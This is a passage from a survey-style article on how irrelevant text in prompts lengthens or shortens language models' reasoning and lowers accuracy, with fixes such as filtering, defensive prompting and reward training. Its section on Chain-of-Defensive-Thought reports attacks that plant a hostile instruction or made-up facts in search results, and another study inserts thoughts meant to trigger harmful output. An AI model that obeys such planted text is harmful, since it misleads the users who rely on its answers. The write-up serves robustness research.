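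### Giving weight to the wrong facts

When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades, longer reasoning changed which facts its predictions depended on. At each budget, Gema and colleagues calculated the correlation between each fact about the students and the predicted grades, then compared it with that fact's correlation with the true grades. Study hours had the strongest correlation with the true grades, at 0.73. Without reasoning, the model's predictions followed study hours fairly closely. As the budget grew, they depended less on study hours and more on sleep, physical activity and stress.

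One student studied 6.2 hours a day, slept 6.4 hours and had 9.0 hours of physical activity. The true grade was 7.3 out of 10. Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. The model treats the 9 hours of activity as a sign of exhaustion in both reasoning traces, and gives it much more weight in the longer one's prediction.

The model's reasoning includes the fact that this student's hours add up to exactly 24, but no conclusion based on it. The hours in three other published records also add up to 24, so physical activity may include whatever time was left after the other activities. If so, 9 hours of physical activity would not mean 9 hours of sport.

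The fixed total also makes the correlations harder to interpret. A student who studies more has less time for everything else, so a prediction can correlate with sleep even if the model gives sleep no weight. A more direct test would move one hour from physical activity to sleep in the same student's record and measure how much the prediction changes at each budget.

Solved examples in the prompt kept the predictions closer to study hours. The models looked for the most similar student among them. For a student with 9.5 study hours and a true grade of 8.98, Claude Opus 4 found an example with 9.4 study hours and a grade of 8.98. It predicted 8.7 without reasoning and 8.9 with a long reasoning trace.

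This method depends on having the right examples. In another version of the data, students who studied more had higher grades overall (correlation 0.63), but within each group the relationship was reversed (about −0.96). The typical error was about 0.2 when the examples came from the student's own group and between 1.2 and 1.5 when they came from a different one. The error stayed the same from 100 to 20,000 reasoning tokens, so longer reasoning did not help the models notice that the examples were unsuitable.

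### Resemblance, uncertainty and attention

The traces described so far show particular errors. *Lost in the Noise* looks for broader signs of distraction in three kinds of measurement. For the first, the researchers turned each question and distractor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity

$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}.$$

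As similarity rose, the models wrote more reasoning tokens and became less accurate. But as distractors grew longer, the models' output became slightly shorter. The researchers conclude that the models spend the extra tokens checking whether similar text is useful.

However, the comparison mixes random documents, old conversations and hard negatives. The most similar pairs are probably mostly hard negatives, which differ from the other two types in more than similarity. Repeating the comparison with hard negatives alone would show whether similarity itself matters.

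The researchers also gave models up to ten hard negatives per question and measured the uncertainty of their output. For each token, they calculated the entropy of the ten most likely candidates,

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_{t,j} \log p_{t,j},$$

which is low when one candidate is almost certain and high when several are about equally likely. The final score uses the ten highest values in an output. It rose steadily as the number of distractors increased.

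A score that averages the ten highest token entropies can rise just because an output is longer. Suppose that 1% of tokens have an entropy of 2.0 and the rest have 0.2. An output of 500 tokens has five high-entropy tokens, so its ten highest values average 1.1. An output of 2,000 tokens has twenty, so its ten highest values average 2.0. The score nearly doubles even though the model is no less certain per token. Since hard negatives also lengthen traces, an experimenter should compare outputs of similar length or average over all the tokens.

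For the third measurement, the researchers recorded how much attention Qwen3-4B-Thinking put on the distractors in Gema and colleagues' counting questions with misleading mathematics. The model put much more attention on the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

This result does not show that attention to the distractor caused the wrong answers. A model may attend to a sentence to dismiss it, as *Lost in the Noise* acknowledges. It may also attend to the distractor because it has already started a wrong calculation that uses the distractor's numbers. A causal test would block attention from the trace to the distractor and check whether wrong answers become right, much as Liu, Yan and colleagues did with the first token of a trace. The block would have to be in place from the beginning, because once the model has copied "61%" into its trace, it can get the number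 from there.

### Continuing an irrelevant thought

A model may be able to tell that a thought is irrelevant and still follow it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They used four kinds of unhelpful thought: those that ramble uninformatively, are irrelevant to the question, slightly change the question, or lead to a wrong answer. The models were good at identifying most of them. But when the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' own traces, accuracy dropped sharply, and the models tended to continue the irrelevant ones.

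Asking a model whether a sentence is relevant is therefore a poor test of whether it will ignore that sentence. A model that can judge relevance when that is its only task may still follow an irrelevant sentence that is already part of the trace. There it has to produce a plausible next step, and continuing the same line of thought is often the most probable one.

Larger models had more trouble than smaller ones recovering from short irrelevant thoughts, even when told to re-evaluate their reasoning. In a related test, the researchers inserted thoughts meant to trigger a harmful response, and the smallest models were the least affected. A larger model is therefore not necessarily safer when irrelevant text is already in the trace.

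The experimenters supplied the inserted thoughts, so the results don't show how often a model would write them itself. But models seem to have similar trouble with their own text, since removing failed branches raised accuracy in Feng and colleagues' experiment.

### When irrelevant text shortens the trace

In all the patterns above, the distractor gives the model more to write about. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) found the opposite effect in *Reasoning Shift*. They gave five models the same problems alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, or after another problem in the same conversation. They also put two problems in one prompt. The table gives some of the average trace lengths and accuracies on olympiad mathematics and GPQA Diamond.

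| Model and test | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | After another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad | 28,771 tokens; 74.5% | 16,415; 67.8% | 17,404; 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, olympiad | 24,180; 73.8% | 11,876; 64.0% | 19,831; 69.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, olympiad | 29,615; 74.8% | 23,380; 70.8% | 30,421; 72.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 10,762; 78.3% | 3,711; 57.6% | 4,476; 72.5% |
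| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPQA | 12,927; 89.6% | 10,922; 89.6% | 3,334; 88.7% |

The largest reduction in trace length was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash Preview when another problem came before the one it had to solve, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When the distractor was Shakespeare's plays, the largest reduction was about 66%, for GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA, where accuracy fell by more than 20 points. Kimi K2 Thinking instead wrote slightly longer traces on olympiad problems when another problem came first.

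Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each and found that accuracy fell mainly on those of medium and high difficulty. On easy problems, the models mostly lost reasoning they didn't need. Even a few hundred irrelevant tokens, much less text than a whole play, shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18% on MATH-500.

In Qwen3-32B's traces for MATH-500, about nine tenths of the reduction in length came after the first candidate answer, when the model would normally check its work. On average, the plays moved that answer from token 797 to token 698 and shortened the rest of the trace from 2,624 tokens to 1,677.

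### Testing why the trace ends early

Irrelevant text in the prompt may make the model end its trace sooner either directly or by changing what the model wrote earlier in the trace. To separate these explanations, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly complete traces and had the model write up to 64 new ones. They varied the amount of irrelevant text in the prompt but kept the trace up to the cut the same. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B ended the trace or used a word that often introduces a check.

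| In the new tokens | No irrelevant text | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the trace | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| "Wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| "Alternatively" | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| "But" | 46% | 38% | 20% |

Because only the prompt changed, the irrelevant text itself must have made the model more likely to stop. The effect varies by model. Of the traces that Gemma 4 31B had written after irrelevant text, 16.1% ended whether or not the plays were present, but 32.9% ended when the conversation included an earlier problem.

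The model's stated confidence changed in the same direction. When Rodionov and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B's traces and had it rate its confidence in the partial solution, it gave the highest rating, "almost certain", to 41% of the traces without irrelevant text and to 85% of the same traces with 16,000 tokens of it. Higher confidence could make the model check its answer less and stop earlier, but the experiment doesn't show that this happened.

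To test whether the missing checks explain the loss in accuracy, Rodionov and colleagues took traces that the models had written with the plays in the prompt and added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end. They then let the models continue, either with the plays still in the prompt or with them removed.

| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Extra check, plays kept | Extra check, plays removed |
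|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

A check without the plays recovered most of the loss for Gemma 4 31B but much less for Qwen3.5-27B, so missing checks at the end probably explain only a small part of Qwen's errors. The checks also worked better without the plays, which suggests that irrelevant text can make a check less effective as well as less likely. With 400 problems, though, a difference of one or two points could be due to chance.

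Reading the traces would have revealed almost none of this. Qwen3-32B rarely mentioned the plays, and when it did, it quickly dismissed them. In one geometry problem, it wrote that Coriolanus becomes consul and goes into exile, wrote that this was irrelevant, and went back to the geometry. An experimenter who only counted mentions of the distractor would classify most of these traces as unaffected. The experimenter therefore has to compare the length of the final checks with and without the irrelevant text, even if the traces never mention it.

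### Why some distractors lengthen a trace and others shorten it

Whether a distractor lengthens or shortens a trace may depend on how closely it resembles the question. A model may need many tokens to work out whether a similar document matters, but it can dismiss a Shakespeare play at once. The similarity results in *Lost in the Noise* fit this hypothesis.

Several other results don't fit this pattern. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the Shakespeare plays with lemmas (proved intermediate results) from olympiad mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B's traces averaged 11,055 tokens, even shorter than the 11,876 with the plays. Python code looks nothing like a question about fruit, yet it lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy. Gema and colleagues also chose GSM-IC problems whose irrelevant sentences shared the question's topic, people and range of numbers, and longer reasoning did no harm.

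It may matter more whether the distractor seems to offer a calculation that could change the answer. A riddle about probabilities or a piece of code does, but an abstract remark usually does not. When Gema and colleagues also added philosophical remarks, facts about cognitive biases and statements about how AI models behave to the counting questions, accuracy fell by at most about 2 percentage points and stayed nearly perfect. The lemmas could fit this explanation too. Rodionov and colleagues' prompt labelled the plays as "Old data", and if the lemmas had the same label, the model had a reason to disregard them.

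The usual length of the trace probably matters too. Counting two fruits takes hardly any reasoning, so a distractor can lengthen the trace but can't shorten it much. A trace for an olympiad problem may contain thousands of tokens of checking, which the model could skip when a distractor is present. Both effects could occur together, with the model spending extra tokens on the distractor and fewer on checking its answer.

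These explanations remain hypotheses because the studies used different models, questions and amounts of text. One experiment could test them by adding short or long distractors, each with or without an apparent calculation, to the same set of moderately difficult problems. The experimenter would count the tokens in each trace that deal with the distractor separately from those that check the answer. Independently varying how closely the distractor's topic resembles the problem's would show whether resemblance has a separate effect.

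### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds the right answer, then returns to the distractor | It is trying to use every fact | Remove the return to the distractor and let the model continue |
| The trace begins by naming a famous problem | False recognition | Reword the question so that it no longer looks familiar |
| Predictions depend on different facts at larger budgets | Drift towards less useful facts | Change one fact at a time and measure the effect |
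| Traces grow as the distractor becomes more like the question | Confusion by resemblance | Use a distractor of the same kind and length on another topic |
| The model can identify a thought as irrelevant but continues it | Failure to recover | Insert the thought into correct traces and measure the loss |
| The trace ends soon after the first candidate answer | Irrelevant text suppresses checks | Rewrite the last 64 tokens with and without that text |
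| The trace wanders without using the distractor | The problem itself is difficult | Run the clean version of the question |

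## Making a model better at ignoring irrelevant information

A developer can make a model less distracted by irrelevant text by changing the prompt or training the model. Changing the prompt is cheaper and works even when the model's weights are not public. Training has produced the largest gains, but mostly in small models and on questions similar to those they trained on. Either approach can also make a model ignore information it needs.

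### Cleaning the prompt

The simplest fix is to keep irrelevant text out of the prompt. Users can start a new conversation for an unrelated question, and developers can give the model only the documents it needs to answer a question. This can recover at most the accuracy lost to the distractor, which was about 21 points for GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA when Shakespeare's plays came before the question.

Irrelevant information should be removed before the model starts to reason. In tests by Rodionov and colleagues, removing the plays only for a final check recovered little of the accuracy that Qwen3.5-27B had lost.

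If the irrelevant text has to stay, its position matters. *Lost in the Noise* recommends putting documents and old messages first and the question last, which requires nothing extra. The evidence is clearest for old conversations. For random documents and hard negatives, the paper describes worse performance when the distractor comes first, which doesn't fit its advice. Developers should therefore try both orders.

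A developer can also have a model filter the prompt first, which takes an extra call for each question. This may work better than having one model filter and reason at once, because models are fairly good at recognising unhelpful text when that is their only task. But the filter is also a language model, so it may fail to remove a hard negative.

*Lost in the Noise* tested more elaborate methods, known as context engineering, with Gemini 3 as the helper model. The first repeatedly rewrites the prompt, the second carries notes from question to question, and the third builds up a "playbook" of advice that could grow to 80,000 tokens. None helped much. The researchers report that the methods removed only some of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information the task needed. These results are weak evidence against a simple filter, because the methods mainly improve instructions and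 notes.

The rarer distractors are, the less often a filter can delete needed facts without lowering overall accuracy. Suppose a model scores 90% on clean prompts, 80% with a distractor and 20% when a needed fact is missing, and that the filter removes nine out of ten distractors. If every prompt has a distractor, the filter raises accuracy as long as it deletes a needed fact from fewer than about 13% of prompts. If only one prompt in ten has a distractor, the limit is about 1.3%.

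A filter that copies relevant sentences word for word is safer than one that rewrites them, since a rewrite can change a number or drop a condition. Keeping the full text available also helps, because the model can go back to it when something seems missing.

### Instructions to name the relevant part

A prompt can leave irrelevant text in place and tell the model to identify the useful parts before it answers. *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought* (Wang, Hosseini and Feizi, 2025) numbers the passages in the prompt and tells the model to find the relevant and reliable ones first. It also includes worked examples in which the response lists those passages' numbers before the answer. In one example, one passage gives 11 as the next number in a sequence and two others give 10. The response identifies those two as reliable and answers 10.

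Wang and colleagues tested 18 models on 100 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and RealTime QA. Each question came with ten passages from a web search. In the attacks, the last passage contained either a hostile instruction or made-up facts that supported a wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions for three of the models.

| Model and prompt | No attack | Hostile instruction | Made-up facts |
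|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard | 60% | 3% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, defensive | 63% | 50% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, standard | 62% | 16% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, defensive | 60% | 51% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defensive | 59% | 63% | 60% |

Across the 18 models, accuracy under the more damaging attack rose by an average of 27.5 points on Natural Questions and 19.9 on RealTime QA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already resisted the attacks, so it had little room to improve. The method adds few tokens, because the model only has to write a short list of numbers before its answer and the standard prompt also included worked examples.

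However, both attacks use misleading text, so the gains may come from the instruction to look for reliable passages rather than relevant ones. The results without an attack are better evidence about irrelevant text, because some of the ten search results probably didn't help with the question. In that setting, the defensive prompt raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on average. The models are also old, and most have no reasoning trace.

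Rodionov and colleagues instead told newer reasoning models to reason as thoroughly as possible. Their prompt, written for DeepSeek V4, had worked best among several they tried. The table gives accuracy on the olympiad problems.

| Model | Alone, standard prompt | Alone, thorough prompt | After Shakespeare, standard prompt | After Shakespeare, thorough prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 70.5% |
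| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 73.8% | 67.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% | 73.9% | 64.0% | 61.8% |

The prompt recovered roughly half of the loss for two models and increased the loss for the third. With 400 problems, changes of this size could partly be due to chance. The prompt also did not stop the plays from shortening the traces. GPT-OSS-120B's traces were 51% shorter after the plays with either prompt, and Qwen3.5-27B's traces after the plays became slightly shorter with the new prompt, even though its accuracy rose. A general request for more effort therefore does not reliably fix the problem.

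### Worked examples

Worked examples can show a model which facts matter. In the experiment by Gema and colleagues, giving Claude Opus 4 example students with their real grades largely stopped it from relying less on study hours when predicting grades. Examples that contain irrelevant text also helped with school arithmetic, according to *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*. Adding examples makes the prompt longer and requires finding ones with known answers.

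Examples can also teach the wrong rule. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, includes questions about whether someone was right to take a bet, which should depend on the bet's expected value. In the worked examples, every good bet had won and every bad bet had lost, so judging by the outcome gave the same answers. Larger models learned to judge by the outcome and consistently failed when a good bet lost. Smaller models answered roughly at random.

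The same could happen with distractors. If the extra number is useless in every example, a model may learn to ignore any number that seems out of place. So some examples should include an odd detail that changes the answer.

### Comparing prompts and training on NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* uses NoisyBench, its set of eleven benchmarks with distractors, to compare prompting with three kinds of training. The prompt tells the model to find and use the relevant parts of the supplied text. For training, the researchers built a separate dataset called NoisyInstruct. Each example has a question and its answer, and some also include a distractor, a helpful passage called a hint, or both.

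Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate responses that contain the answer and the helpful passage. Outcome-reward training uses GRPO and rewards correct answers in the right format. The fourth method adds the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), which also rewards the model for finding the helpful passage. The scores below are harmonic means of the eleven results, so the lowest results count most.

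| Model and distractor | Untreated | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random document | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, old conversation | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negative | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random document | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
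| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, old conversation | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negative | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, random document | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, old conversation | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, hard negative | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

Prompting usually made little difference, and fine-tuning lowered the score in eight of the nine rows. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities a model already had. Outcome rewards helped Qwen3-4B in all three conditions but hardly changed the larger Qwen3-30B's score.

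With hard negatives, most of Qwen3-4B's improvement came from the outcome reward, which raised its score from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding RARE raised it another 1.9 points, to 33.4. With random documents, adding RARE raised the score by 17.4 points, from 38.1 to 55.5.

The harmonic mean of 55.5 must be an error, because a harmonic mean can never be higher than the ordinary average, which is 51.0 for the same eleven results. Recalculating it gives 44.6, so the gain from RARE is 6.5 points instead of 17.4. Most of that gain comes from the logic benchmark BBEH-Mini, where the result rose from 15.9 to 33.4. Without BBEH-Mini, the score rises from 44.4 to 46.2, about the same small gain as with hard negatives.

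The starting point for Qwen3-4B is also uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, the trained model is Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, but that model scored 32.7 with hard negatives in the paper's main test, compared with 24.6 here. Measured from 32.7, training added less than one point. The comparison between the two rewards is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the score before training, and RARE did better in all nine rows.

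### How the Rationale-Aware Reward works

An outcome reward cannot distinguish a model that found the right passage from one that guessed or remembered the answer. RARE adds a separate check:

1. The prompt contains a question, a distractor and a hint that helps with the question without giving the answer.
2. The model reasons and answers. It also copies or paraphrases the helpful information between a pair of reference tags.
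3. A judge, which is another language model, compares the text between the tags with the correct reference and gives it 1 or 0.
4. A judge also checks whether the final answer is right.
5. GRPO combines the rewards and compares the model's attempts at the same question.

The judge is one of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b according to the main text and gpt-oss-120b according to the appendix. The researchers sampled three attempts per question. The table shows how the extra reward could change the advantages, assuming both rewards count equally and leaving out the format reward.

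| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Outcome reward plus RARE | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right reference | 1 | +0.71 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Right answer, wrong reference | 1 | +0.71 | 1 | −0.71 |
| Wrong answer, right reference | 0 | −1.41 | 1 | −0.71 |

Training with the outcome reward alone encourages the first two attempts equally, although the second relied on the wrong text. RARE encourages only the first. RARE also helps when all three answers are right or all three are wrong. The outcome reward is then the same for every attempt, so the model can't learn from it, but the references may still differ.

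During training with RARE, the share of traces that followed a distractor fell while the outcome reward rose. Scores also improved on prompts without distractors, perhaps because NoisyInstruct includes clean examples.

A model can name the right passage without using it. In one published output from a model trained with RARE, the text between the tags comes after the calculation and repeats its result. A developer could check whether the model uses the helpful passage by changing a fact in it and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

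The hints are also easier to recognise than much of the relevant text in real prompts. Their writing instructions specify an encyclopedia-style document that explains useful concepts or methods. One hint, for a problem about tangent lines, contains most of the algebra. A model that learns to look for such explanations could still overlook a short remark that changes the answer.

RARE needs the most resources of the methods compared. Each training question needs a hint and often a distractor, and a judge model must evaluate every attempt. For the two smaller models, the researchers used four GPUs for the judge and another four for the model in training.

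*The Curse of Helpfulness (2026)* offers a reason to expect reinforcement learning to help when the distractor is an instruction. Every model its researchers evaluated assigned lower perplexity, and so higher probability, to responses that ignored the distracting instruction than to responses that followed it. Training would then only have to strengthen an existing preference. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a fairly small set of 2,000 generated examples.

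### Training on strong distractors

Fine-tuning did much better in GSM-DC, the arithmetic test in which software controls the distractors. Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 solution steps. They compared training sets with no distractors, light, medium or hard distraction, and a mixture of levels. For a two-step problem, light means at most two distractors and hard means five or more. The table gives step accuracy, the share of solutions in which every equation is right.

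| Training set | Distractors, up to 15 steps | Distractors, 16–22 steps | Clean, up to 15 steps | Clean, 16–22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 35.9% | 13.2% | 82.0% | 17.1% |
| Light | 64.8% | 6.9% | 67.3% | 7.1% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 7.2% | 69.4% | 10.0% |
| Hard | 78.0% | 18.6% | 82.3% | 19.9% |
| Mixed | 73.2% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 15.6% |

Training with hard distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors, and the model matched one trained only on clean problems when tested on clean problems. Training with light distractors also improved accuracy on problems with distractors if they were of familiar length. But it lowered accuracy on clean problems by about 15 points, and it also lowered accuracy on longer problems, with or without distractors. Adding a few easy distractors to the training data may therefore do more harm than good.

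The new problems in this test are longer than the training problems, but their distractors use the same sentence patterns. The gain on them was modest, from 13.2% to 18.6%. The shared patterns may explain why fine-tuning worked here and failed on NoisyBench, where the test questions had little in common with the training questions. The GSM-DC results show that a small model can learn to ignore one family of distractors, but not that it would ignore other kinds of irrelevant text, such as a Shakespeare play.

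Fine-tuning all the model's weights made it more robust to distractors than fine-tuning with LoRA, which uses less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. The difference was smaller when the training data contained distractors.

Yang and colleagues then added a search that runs while the model answers. At each step, the model proposes several possible next steps, and a second model, trained to recognise irrelevant steps and arithmetic errors, scores them. The search continues from the best. For the model trained on hard distractors, this raised accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2% on the longer problems, but only from 78.0% to 79.5% on problems of familiar length. The model trained on medium distractors gained the most, 6.3 points, but still reached only 13.5% on the longer problems. Unlike training, the search adds computation to every question.

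Rodionov and colleagues used fine-tuning to counter the opposite problem, reasoning traces that become too short. They took 10% of the data used to train Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT to reason and added irrelevant text to about three quarters of that sample, either a passage of Shakespeare or earlier exchanges on other subjects. They then trained the model further on this sample and tested it on MATH-500.

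| Irrelevant text in the test | Before: accuracy, tokens | After: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5%; 2,671 | 96.1%; 2,869 |
| Earlier exchanges, 16,000 tokens | 92.2%; 1,781 | 94.5%; 2,674 |
| Earlier exchanges, 32,000 tokens | 89.1%; 1,611 | 89.8%; 2,606 |
| Shakespeare, 32,000 tokens | 91.4%; 1,908 | 93.8%; 2,806 |

The training nearly restored the length of the traces, even with twice as much irrelevant text as in the training examples. It did much less to reduce the accuracy lost to that text. With 32,000 tokens of earlier exchanges, the loss rose from 5.4 points before training to 6.3 after. With Shakespeare, it fell from 3.1 points to 2.3. Accuracy rose in every condition, including the one without irrelevant text, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at mathematics. Training a second copy of the model on the same examples without the added text would show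 how much.

### Testing whether a model ignores too much

A model that ignored every unusual detail would get a perfect score on most distractor tests, because the unusual detail never matters in them. The same model could overlook a drug allergy mentioned once in a long medical record. Accuracy on clean prompts is only a partial check for this problem, since a clean prompt may contain nothing unusual. GSM-DC's clean problems are a somewhat better check because they require the model to use a whole chain of statements, but those statements all look alike, so the problems don't test whether the model uses an unusual detail when it matters.

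A better test pairs each question that contains a distractor with a version in which the odd detail is relevant. One way to make the pair is to keep the text and change the question:

| Detail in the prompt | Question that doesn't need it | Question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange | How many fruits are there? (2) | According to the riddle, how likely are those two varieties? (61%) |
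| Five of Sunday's 88 kiwis are smaller than average | How many kiwis did Oliver pick in all? (190) | How many of Sunday's kiwis are not smaller than average? (83) |
| The number of Seafood Supermarkets is the sum of three other quantities | How many Meat Markets are there? (16) | How many Seafood Supermarkets are there? (23) |

These questions are fairly easy because their wording points to the detail. In a harder pair, the question stays the same but the meaning of the detail changes. Oliver still has 190 kiwis if five of Sunday's are small, but he has 185 if five of them are rotten and he throws them away. The prompts look almost the same, so a model has to work out how the detail affects the answer. A model that always ignores the five kiwis, or always subtracts them, gets one of the two prompts wrong.

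The experimenter should run both versions before and after the repair and report the scores separately. Suppose a repair raises accuracy from 80% to 92% when the detail is irrelevant but lowers it from 95% to 80% when the detail matters. An ordinary distractor test would show only the 12-point gain, even though average accuracy over the two versions fell from 87.5% to 86%. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how often such details matter in the prompts the model will receive and how serious it is to miss one. With 200 questions per version, the test has a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%.

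Recording how the model failed also helps. The experimenter can check whether a filter kept the needed sentence before the model answers, and whether a model trained on RARE put the sentence between the reference tags. GSM-DC's path accuracy already requires a solution to use every necessary quantity and no others, so the experimenter only has to count missing quantities separately from extra ones.

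The pairs should come from a different source than the training data and vary in subject, position and wording. Otherwise a model could pass by recognising a familiar sentence pattern. The test should also cover several reasoning lengths, because a longer trace gives the model more chances to return to a detail it wrongly dismissed.

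## Making a model spend its tokens where they help

Extra reasoning tokens are worth generating as long as the accuracy they add justifies the extra compute. Some methods apply this rule while the model is writing its trace, and others train the model to choose a suitable length. Most of the evidence for both comes from questions without distractors, and a method can save tokens without making a model better at ignoring irrelevant text.

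### When more tokens are worth their cost

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, write the value of spending *n* tokens on question *q* as

$$U_q(n) = P(\text{correct} \mid q, n) - \lambda\,C(n),$$

where *C*(*n*) is the cost of the tokens and *λ* converts that cost into right answers. The model should keep reasoning while the gain in accuracy from a few more tokens exceeds their cost.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point and every 1,000 tokens used subtracts 0.05. On an ordinary question, accuracy is 60% with 1,000 tokens, 75% with 2,000 and 80% with 4,000. On a question with a distractor, accuracy falls from 90% to 85% and then to 80% over the same budgets.

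| Question and step | Gain in accuracy | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 1,000 to 2,000 | +0.15 | 0.05 | +0.10 |
| Ordinary, 2,000 to 4,000 | +0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| With distractor, 1,000 to 2,000 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| With distractor, 2,000 to 4,000 | −0.05 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

The ordinary question should get 2,000 tokens. Comparing only the smallest and largest budgets would hide this, because going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens looks worthwhile, with a gain of 0.20 and a token penalty of 0.15. If the penalty were only 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the step from 2,000 to 4,000 would be worthwhile too. On the question with the distractor, longer reasoning isn't worthwhile even with no penalty, because it lowers accuracy.

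A developer who sets one budget for all prompts will not see this harm in the average. If nine prompts in ten are ordinary, average accuracy rises from 63% to 76% and then to 80% as the budget grows, so a developer following the rule would choose 2,000 tokens for every prompt. Accuracy on the prompts with distractors would then fall by 5 points.

The rule also assumes that each step brings a smaller gain than the one before. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on zebra puzzles rose, fell and recovered as its budget grew, so stopping at the first step that is not worthwhile could miss a later gain. It is safer to calculate the net value at every budget tested and choose the budget where it is highest. The accuracies should come from runs at different requested budgets, not from comparing traces whose lengths varied naturally.

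### Facts the model does not know

Longer reasoning barely helps on some questions because the model doesn't know the answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without search on three sets of factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say they didn't know.

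OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy hardly changed. On FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. On SimpleQA, another question set, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved by over 6 points as the budget rose from 256 tokens to 1,024. The smallest budgets often cut off their reasoning before it was complete.

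False answers often became more common with more effort. Gpt-oss-20b's share of false answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new ones were on questions it had declined at low effort. The two models that gave fewer false answers, Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, did so mainly because they declined more questions.

In one of gpt-oss-20b's traces, a guess that an event happened "maybe in 2005" became a confident claim, backed by details the model had made up. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also report that wrong final answers appeared 17% of the way through traces at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. But the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so the model generated roughly three times as many tokens before settling on a wrong answer, and then had many more left in which to repeat it.

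Information theory sets a limit on what reasoning can add here. If there are *m* equally likely answers and the trained model contains *I* bits of information about the right one, then

$$P(\text{wrong}) \geq 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 m}.$$

With 1,000 possible answers and 3 bits of information, the model must fail to give the right answer at least 60% of the time. The limit applies equally to one long trace and to a vote among many, because both draw only on the same model. It doesn't apply in the same way to a math problem, where the answer follows from the prompt. A search tool can remove the limit by supplying new information. When GPT-5 mini could search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that need hard-to-find documents. More reasoning didn't change its accuracy when it couldn't search.

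For factual questions, the utility therefore needs a penalty for false answers. Suppose more effort raises the share of right answers from 20% to 21% and the share of false ones from 10% to 35%. Accuracy alone would show a small improvement. But if a false answer does half as much harm as a right one does good, the utility before any deduction for tokens falls from 0.15 to 0.035.

### Stopping when the answer has settled

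Early stopping ends a trace once the model seems to have its answer. At intervals, the software copies the trace and makes the model give a trial answer from the copy. If several trial answers in a row agree, the trace ends. Otherwise, the model continues the original trace. Zhai and colleagues tested a different stopping signal, a number repeated in the trace, and it failed. A repeated number is more likely than a trial answer to be an intermediate result.

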